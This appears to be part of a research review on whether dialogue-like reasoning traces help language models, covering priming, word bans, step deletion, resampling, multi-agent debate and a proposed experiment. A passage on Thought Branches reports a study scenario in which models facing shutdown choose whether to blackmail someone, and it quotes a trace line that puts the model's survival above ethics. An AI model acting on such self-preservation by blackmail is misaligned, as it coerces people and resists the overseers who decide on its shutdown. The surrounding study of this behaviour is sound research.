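### Priming models without speakers

Gandhi and colleagues had already used training samples close to such monologues in the study on which Kim and colleagues modelled this experiment. Gandhi's team fine-tuned the same two small models on samples that demonstrated cognitive behaviours and had no cast of characters, a step they call priming.

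Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five main sets of samples. One combined all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and the other three paired backtracking with verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining. Both models improved substantially after priming with backtracking. Since all five sets included backtracking, the experiment doesn't show what the other three behaviours would achieve without it.

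Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification in models primed with all four behaviours, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. The latter two survived, however, in models that had learned them together with backtracking alone. Whether a behaviour lasts therefore depends partly on what else the model can do, so its survival isn't a simple measure of its usefulness.

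The same kind of check would be useful for the dialogue-trained models. If they still wrote in several voices at step 250, the voices might be helping them solve problems, but if the voices faded while accuracy kept rising, the dialogues would look more like a temporary way to teach the models to search.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that when they primed Qwen with samples whose reasoning was empty, it stopped exploring the behaviours it would otherwise have used. A monologue that goes straight to the right answer isn't empty, but it might also teach a model that puzzles don't require searching. If so, part of the gap between dialogues and monologues could come from harm done by the monologues, which serve as the control.

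The evidence for such harm is mixed. Fine-tuning on monologues clearly helped Qwen at first. The published curves show it far ahead of the version without fine-tuning by step 40, although the technology news site VentureBeat reported that monologue training did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Llama's monologue version, however, levelled off at around 18%, while the unprimed Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' study reached about 30% by the end of training. The two studies may have scored answers differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

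Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, which they filtered to increase the frequency of the four behaviours. With reinforcement learning, this Llama improved along much the same path as Qwen. It had no Countdown solutions to imitate, so the gain can't come from familiarity with the puzzle's format.

Together, these results favour the simpler explanation that the dialogues worked because they contained checks and fresh attempts, and a small model needs to see some of these before reinforcement learning can build on them. Separate characters are evidently not necessary, but conversational wording may still matter. Gandhi and colleagues define backtracking partly by the phrase "This approach won't work because...", which Kim and colleagues' judge could easily count as a conflict of perspectives. Gandhi and colleagues'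 samples may therefore have contained many objections, even though they had no named speakers.

### Training on solutions that end in the wrong answer

In another condition, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with samples that showed all four behaviours but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, this model performed as well as the one primed with correct solutions. They conclude that the presence of the behaviours matters more than the correctness of the answers.

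James Evans, who co-wrote the society-of-thought study, told VentureBeat of a similar result with dialogues. He said his team had also trained a model on conversations that led to the wrong answer, and that it "performed just as well" after reinforcement learning. He took this to mean that the habit of exploring solutions was what mattered for new problems.

The interview contains no figures, and Kim and colleagues describe training only on dialogues with correct answers in their account of the method. Two details hint that they ran a further experiment. They label one condition "Conversation → Correct", a name that would make most sense if there were also an incorrect version. They also write in their discussion that the benefit lies "not in the correctness of initial reasoning", which their published comparison can't show because both formats used correct solutions. Evans's claim is believable,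 particularly as Gandhi and colleagues found the same thing, but without accuracies or a description of the samples, we can't tell how close "just as well" was.

Even with full data, we could learn little about speakers from this result. If samples with wrong answers work as well as samples with right ones, in both dialogue and monologue, then the final answer matters little in either format. A Countdown solution with a wrong answer can still contain a dozen correct sums and sensible decisions to abandon them, with an error only in the last line. It would be more surprising if models learned equally well from samples with incorrect checks, such as checks that reject sums that do reach the target.

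### From arithmetic to political claims

If dialogues teach a general way of thinking, the benefit should carry over to other tasks. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge political claims. The data were 23,299 statements by politicians, news outlets and social media users, taken from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which the researchers reduced to true, half true and false.

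On political claims, the dialogue-trained models improved faster early in training than models with no fine-tuning. This is the paper's main evidence that conversational training generalises beyond arithmetic, but the experiment didn't include models trained on monologues. On Countdown, training on monologues alone had given Qwen a large head start, so almost any sensible fine-tuning might have produced a similar early lead on political claims. The models could have benefited from learning to put their reasoning and answer in the expected places, or from practising writing out steps before answering.

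The dialogues in this test also came from a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rather than the Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct used in the main experiment. Small models often improve when they imitate a stronger one, whatever format it writes in. A control set of GPT-4.1 monologues would have let the researchers change only the format while keeping the same teacher model.

Political claims are also an awkward test of reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model without internet access can't look up how a senator voted. It can only draw on what it remembers from training or on clues in the wording. Three of PolitiFact's six ratings count as false after the recoding, so a model could probably improve quickly just by answering "false" more often. Such shortcuts would appear early in training, which is also when the dialogue-trained models had their advantage. Accuracy for each of the three categories would show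 whether the models had learned to tell claims apart or just which answer was most common.

VentureBeat concluded from the training experiments that companies should stop discarding engineering logs and Slack threads in which people solved problems by trial and error. The experiments used tidy, synthetic conversations, which a larger model wrote by following instructions about personas and disagreement, and tested their effect on two small models. Real discussions might be good training data, but the experiments didn't include any.

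### Training a model to speak as several characters

*DialogueReason* (2025) uses a system prompt to have the model set up characters in a defined setting and solve the problem through their conversation. It then trains the model to reason in this form, using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The aim was to make reasoning more varied and coherent than an ordinary monologue.

Because the prompt requests the characters, the experiment can't show that models invent them unprompted. It is relevant because two of the trained models differed. The one trained from a base model produced dialogues close to natural conversation. The one trained from QwQ adopted the characters, but each still spoke in something like a monologue.

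That result is odd if QwQ's ordinary traces already contain a lively exchange among distinct perspectives. In the main study, QwQ differed from its instruction-tuned counterpart even more than R1 did, in both conversational behaviours and personality diversity. One might expect such a model to find dialogue easy, since it would only have to name the perspectives it was already using. Instead, the characters in *DialogueReason* seem to have inherited a habit of reasoning alone at length. QwQ's long training may have fixed its style so firmly that a new prompt couldn't change it. But the result fits better with a single writer who questions and corrects itself at length, and keeps doing so when asked to play several parts.

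## Deleting, rewriting and assigning roles

Steering and training both change the model. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and alter its trace, by banning words, deleting steps or making the model rewrite a passage. If the conversation in a trace helps, removing it should make the answers worse.

### Banning "wait" and similar words

A language model scores every token it could write next and uses those scores to choose one. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) lowered the scores of certain words so far that the model practically never chose them. They picked the words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "oh", "maybe", "check", "verify" and "again".

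They then tested three reasoning models with and without the ban, running each set of problems five times.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed, although the traces were 13% to 31% shorter. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a change of two percentage points is about three attempts out of 150. QwQ-32B, one of the two reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied, did about as well without the words that made its traces sound like an argument.

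The scoring may have hidden some of the ban's harm. Any attempt that reached 32,768 tokens counted as wrong, and shorter traces reach that limit less often. The ban could therefore have removed some good reasoning but made up for the lost points by helping the models finish.

Under the ban, the models could drop much of their wording and still check their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid root of an equation and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it went through essentially the same algebra five times. However, Wang and colleagues didn't count conflicts or shifts of perspective, and a trace may still contain disagreement when the model can't write "but".

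Accuracy fell further in the smaller versions of Qwen3, which have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They lost more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These versions were distilled, meaning that they learned to reason by imitating the output of larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the traces they copied. If so, the same dependence could affect the steering experiment on Countdown, which also used a distilled model.

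But *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that a similar intervention on a still smaller model, which DeepSeek distilled from R1, barely reduced accuracy at any of five difficulty levels. The intervention penalised "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". It shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens.

The two studies used different models and problems, and a penalty may be milder than a ban. Their word lists also differ, since only the longer one includes "check" and "verify". Distilled models may depend more on words for checking than on words for conversation. Testing both lists on the same model would show whether that is right.

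The second study also found that inserting "wait" once raised the probability of another "wait" about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. A trace with thirty uses of "wait" may therefore contain far fewer than thirty separate reconsiderations.

### Altering and deleting individual steps

A model that can't write "wait" will continue its reasoning in some other way. To test which steps of a finished trace the answer depends on, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step and used the cue "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately. If the model's confidence in its original answer barely changes, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

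They did this twice for each step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. The second test can reveal a step that would support the answer if the others failed. The "true-thinking score" is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 10% when they aren't. The score is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21.

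Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has minimal effect on the answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy.

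They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened this way, and its accuracy on the competition problems stayed at 88%. The paper says this shortened the model's reasoning by 66%, but by the paper's own figures the average fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third.

Checks can also have no effect on the answer. In a pair of examples, a model correctly recalculates part of its solution, and the researchers then corrupt the numbers that came before. The model uses its recalculation to reach the right answer in one example, but ignores it and gives a wrong answer in the other. An LLM judge would label both passages the same way, so counting verifications or objections can't show how many of them affected the answer.

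Weiyan Shi, who co-wrote the study, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that traces need careful review because they "may not be linked to the final output". This is a fair warning against reading a trace as a record of how the model got its answer. The study's method has two weaknesses as a test of social roles. It works by altering numbers, so it can't be applied to an objection that contains none, such as "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". It also makes the model answer immediately, but an objection is useful mostly for its effect on what the model writes next.

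Deleting steps from a finished trace can similarly miss what those steps contributed. If an objection led the model to a better method, deleting the objection leaves that method in the trace.

### Writing the trace again from a chosen sentence

Measuring how a sentence influences everything after it requires having the model generate the rest of the trace again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Thought Anchors*, which they call resampling. One of their examples asks how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In the thirteenth sentence, the model turns to converting the number into decimal and then binary, which leads it to 19.

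To test a sentence like this one, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They excluded the replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers between the two sets.

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose that 90% of the continuations with the sentence answer 19 and 10% answer 20. With a different sentence in its place, 40% answer 19 and 60% answer 20. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

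0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75

If replacing the sentence made no difference to the answers, the result would be 0.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, were usually the most important. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations scored highest, and in the base-16 example the test missed the thirteenth sentence. The scores in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* also come from immediate answers, so they probably understate the importance of sentences that change the model's direction.

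This is some of the better evidence for the society-of-thought thesis, although Bogdan and colleagues weren't testing it. Their example of an uncertain sentence begins "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", which Kim and colleagues' judge would probably label as a conflict of perspectives. If such sentences change the answer more than calculations do, the conversational parts of a trace are part of how the model reaches its answer.

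However, their example of a planning sentence is "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", which contains no disagreement. Plans and objections both determine what the model does next. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the decision from that of the voice, because a replacement changes both. Replacements that keep the decision but drop the "Wait" would help most, but the researchers likely set these aside for being too similar. Ten problems and one main model are also a small basis for a general claim.

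Removing an idea from a reasoning trace can also make it look unimportant, because the model may write it again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing. They counted the attempts this took and then measured how the outcome changed.

They tried this on a scenario in which a model is about to be shut down and has information it could use for blackmail. They tested four reasoning models, including R1-0528, the release used in the main study. Some traces contained lines that sound much like a character speaking, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These lines were the easiest to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Planning sentences had a larger effect. Choosing whether to blackmail someone is very different from solving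 a puzzle, but the result is a reason not to assume that the lines that sound most like a character drive what the model does.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of adding a sentence to a trace. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten doubts and ethical questions had little effect on the outcome. Doubts that the model itself produced at the same point in the trace had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored a sentence that didn't fit its reasoning.

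In mathematics, by contrast, 65% of handwritten sentences changed the model's approach, compared with 55% of the sentences it generated itself, and the model ignored only 9% of the handwritten ones. So if a researcher rewrites the voice of a trace by hand and finds no effect, that may only be because the model wouldn't have generated the new text, although this seems less likely in mathematics than with blackmail.

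### Whether the words have to mean anything

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University objects to reading traces as thought at all (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). The group accepts that models do better when they write a trace first, but denies that this shows the trace is a meaningful account of how the model reached its answer. A model trained on human writing will produce "hmm" and "aha" because people write such things while working, and the trace's resemblance to human thought may be accidental.

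Ordinary traces are hard to check for validity, so the group trained models on mazes together with the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A program can verify every step of such a trace. The models sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path, and the validity of the trace was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

Then the group paired each maze with the trace for a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two kinds. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than whether the traces make sense.

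Llama and Qwen models that answered questions in ordinary language showed a similar result. Those fine-tuned on incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers outperformed those fine-tuned on correct reasoning. The paper also cites other researchers' work in which models learned well from solutions full of wrong arithmetic.

As an alternative explanation, they propose that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to answer correctly:

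P(correct | T + PA) > P(correct | T)

Training teaches the model to produce such text for itself, and the text need not make sense to a human reader. On this view, a conversational trace could raise accuracy by acting as a cue, without any conversation taking place.

The paper directly criticises Kim and colleagues, grouping their work with analyses that are "often qualitative" and don't connect the story in the trace to the final result. This is too harsh, because Kim and colleagues' steering and training experiments, despite other problems, are interventions with measured results.

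The maze experiments also don't show that an ordinary model ignores its trace. A model trained only on swapped traces is likely to learn that the trace is irrelevant to the maze. In R1's training, by contrast, a useful calculation in the trace could lead to a reward. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* found steps whose removal sharply lowers accuracy, which suggests that reasoning models do rely on some of what they write.

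The group also argues that "aha" can't mark a sudden change inside the model, because each step differs from the last by only one added token. That may be true of the model's permanent state, but inserting a single "wait" showed that one token can matter a great deal. "Aha" could therefore trigger an insight even if it doesn't mark one.

The position paper's claim is limited to what a trace means to a user. It explicitly exempts research into how the tokens help the model, such as *Thought Anchors*. The society-of-thought thesis involves both questions. The paper leaves open whether conversational text improves accuracy, but the claim that the text comes from several perspectives is the kind of reading it warns against.

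Quanta's essay presents the opposing view by quoting Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who says of the company's models that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He is responding to a different critique, by researchers at Apple, and attributes their findings to a quirk of models that are now obsolete. As evidence, he points to the published chain of thought behind OpenAI's 2026 proof about the unit distance problem in geometry. But Quanta notes that OpenAI released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. We can't tell from this summary what voices, if any, were in the original.

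The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings on small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Kim and colleagues also worked with open models, so the same caveat applies to their findings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces, so outside researchers can't check them.

The essay also mentions a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. But when Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reasoning in their samples with placeholder tokens, Llama gained almost nothing on Countdown. So the meaning of a trace may be dispensable for some tasks and some kinds of training, but not for all.

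The group's strongest practical point may come from one of its studies, in which people trusted an answer more when they also saw the trace or a summary of the trace, whether or not the answer was correct. A trace that sounds like several careful colleagues arguing might be especially persuasive, including to researchers who read traces.

### Giving roles to models

If roles help, developers could assign them instead of waiting for them to appear. A common way to do this is to open a prompt with a persona, such as "You are an expert chemist". But this assigns only one role, so it doesn't test whether several roles do better by disagreeing.

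Researchers have studied disagreement mostly by running several copies of a model, or several different models, as separate "agents". In a typical debate, each agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After a few rounds, a majority vote determines the final answer. Higher accuracy than a single agent's could come from the discussion or simply from having more answers to count, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote on the agents' first answers.

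Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five agents and seven sets of questions.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate on average, even though it used less computation. The debating agents had to produce the same first answers and then go through one or more further rounds. With the same amount of computation, voting could have used more agents and might have done better still.

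For Qwen, voting's average lead over debate comes from a set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and the best form of debate only 84%. Without that set, voting and a two-round debate are practically tied, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting stays ahead. Debate's poor result on arithmetic is a slight problem for the social account, because most of that account's own experiments use arithmetic.

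Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate shouldn't help. They treat an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, and each answer it hears adds one to the corresponding weight. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then hears from another agent just like itself. With a probability of 60%, the other agent is right and the belief rises to 4/6. With a probability of 40%, the other agent is wrong and it falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

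0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. Individual debates can go well or badly, but on average they go nowhere.

The proof depends on agents that count answers and don't weigh reasons. In a good argument, a correct objection should be more persuasive than an incorrect one, but the model's assumptions exclude this. Choi and colleagues recognise the limitation and improved debate by giving correct answers more influence. So discussion can still help, but only if the participants are better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, and right answers are easy to recognise in Countdown.

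Debate between agents can make their answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, all ten groups did worse after two rounds of debate than if they had voted at the start. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, seven of the ten did worse. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, six did better.

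Agents often gave up correct answers to agree with the others. The debate prompt may have encouraged this with its instruction to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice". The group with one of each model was an exception, gaining 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K, though it lost 1.2 on CommonsenseQA. Perhaps diversity helps when the members really differ, as models from three companies do.

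Kim and colleagues could accept most of this, because these agents were so agreeable. A team led by Yuichi Sei at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo tried to make agents less polite. According to Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder*, the team gave them personalities based on the Big Five traits and, in one version, let them interrupt as soon as they spotted a mistake and stay silent when they had nothing to add.

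On 1,000 MMLU questions, the accuracy was:

| | Fixed order | Flexible order | Flexible order with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent starts with a wrong answer | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Two agents start with wrong answers | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |

The gains are large, but they come from changing which agents may speak and when. The figures don't show that personality itself made the difference, because they don't compare agents with and without personalities.

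They also lack a comparison with voting. If there were three agents and only one started with a wrong answer, an initial vote would always have been right, while even the discussion with interruptions was right only 79.2% of the time. If two of the three started out wrong, a vote would almost never have been right, so reaching 49.5% through discussion would be a large improvement. Whether discussion is better than voting would then depend on how often the majority starts out wrong.

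### Why separate agents are only indirect evidence

A trace differs from a group of agents in ways that matter for all these results. Agents give their first answers independently, so a majority vote partly cancels out their mistakes. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 68% of the time. The perspectives in a trace lack this advantage because each one depends on everything written before it, and no majority vote combines them at the end. A single model can also easily repeat work, as the Countdown model did with its earlier sums.

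Agents can also be different models with different knowledge, whereas the voices in a trace share one network.

The failures of debating agents may not carry over to single traces either. An agent that gives way to the majority is responding to messages from others, under instructions to take them into account. A reasoning model learned to write its trace while being trained to get the answer right, and that training could have taught it when to stick to a position. So neither the poor results from debating agents nor the good results from rude ones settle whether the society-of-thought thesis is true. The poor results do show that dialogue doesn't automatically help, so evidence for the thesis has to come from experiments on single traces.

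### Separating the voice from the checking

In nearly all the experiments on single traces, conversational wording and checking change together. To pull them apart, researchers could write each trace in four versions, with a social or a neutral voice and with the checks either kept or removed. Here is what that might look like for the puzzle of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

| | Checks kept | Checks removed |
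|---|---|---|
| **Social voice** | "How about (30 − 25) × 4? But that's 20, and we need 32. Let's add the 3 first." | "How about (30 − 25) × 4? That's 20. Hmm, I'd rather we add the 3 first." |
| **Neutral voice** | "(30 − 25) × 4 = 20. This does not equal 32. Next, add 3 before multiplying." | "(30 − 25) × 4 = 20. Next, add 3 before multiplying." |

All four versions try the same sums in the same order. The researchers would have to add harmless text, such as a restatement of the rules, to make the lengths equal. They would also need readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment to confirm that the neutral versions contain as many checks as the social ones.

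The model would then finish each version and give an answer. These invented accuracies show the main patterns that could emerge:

| Social, with checks | Neutral, with checks | Social, no checks | Neutral, no checks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | Checking helps and the voice is only style |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | The voice helps, with or without checks |
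| 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | The voice makes checks more effective |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | Either one is enough |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Neither matters here |

The first pattern would favour the account that Gandhi and colleagues give, in which cognitive behaviours produce the benefit whoever seems to be speaking. The second would be very hard to explain on that account. The third comes closest to what Kim and colleagues propose, since they think that models verify and backtrack through conversation. It shows an interaction, in which the voice adds 10 points when there are checks and nothing when there aren't. In the fourth pattern, a social voice might be prompting the model to make checks that it doesn't write down.

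Even the second and third patterns would show only that a social voice helps. The wording could work as a cue even if no distinct reasoners produce it.

The first pattern could also be misleading, because conversation may help by making a model check its work more often, and fixing the number of checks in advance would remove that benefit. Testing this would require a second experiment, in which the model reads only the opening of a trace, in one voice or the other, and writes the rest itself. If the social opening led to more checks and better answers, the voice would matter because it prompts checking, even if it added nothing once the checks were written.

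Handwritten openings may not match the model's style, so it would be safer to have the model write many continuations and select those with the right voice, as Macar and colleagues did with doubts. The experiment also has to be fairly large. With 1,024 puzzles in each version and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is about 3 points, so a 4-point effect could easily be noise, though a 10-point effect would be obvious.

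None of these studies varies conversational voice and checking independently. The dialogues that Kim and colleagues compared with monologues may also have contained more mistakes and corrections. Gandhi and colleagues varied the checks but didn't control the voice. Wang and colleagues banned "oh" and "verify" together.

That last experiment would be the easiest to adapt. A researcher could split the banned words into two groups, "wait", "hmm", "oh" and "but" in one and "check", "double-check" and "verify" in the other, then run QwQ-32B with neither group banned, each group banned alone, and both banned. This would be a rough version of the design, because models keep checking even without the words for it. The researcher would therefore have to count the checks that remain in each condition.
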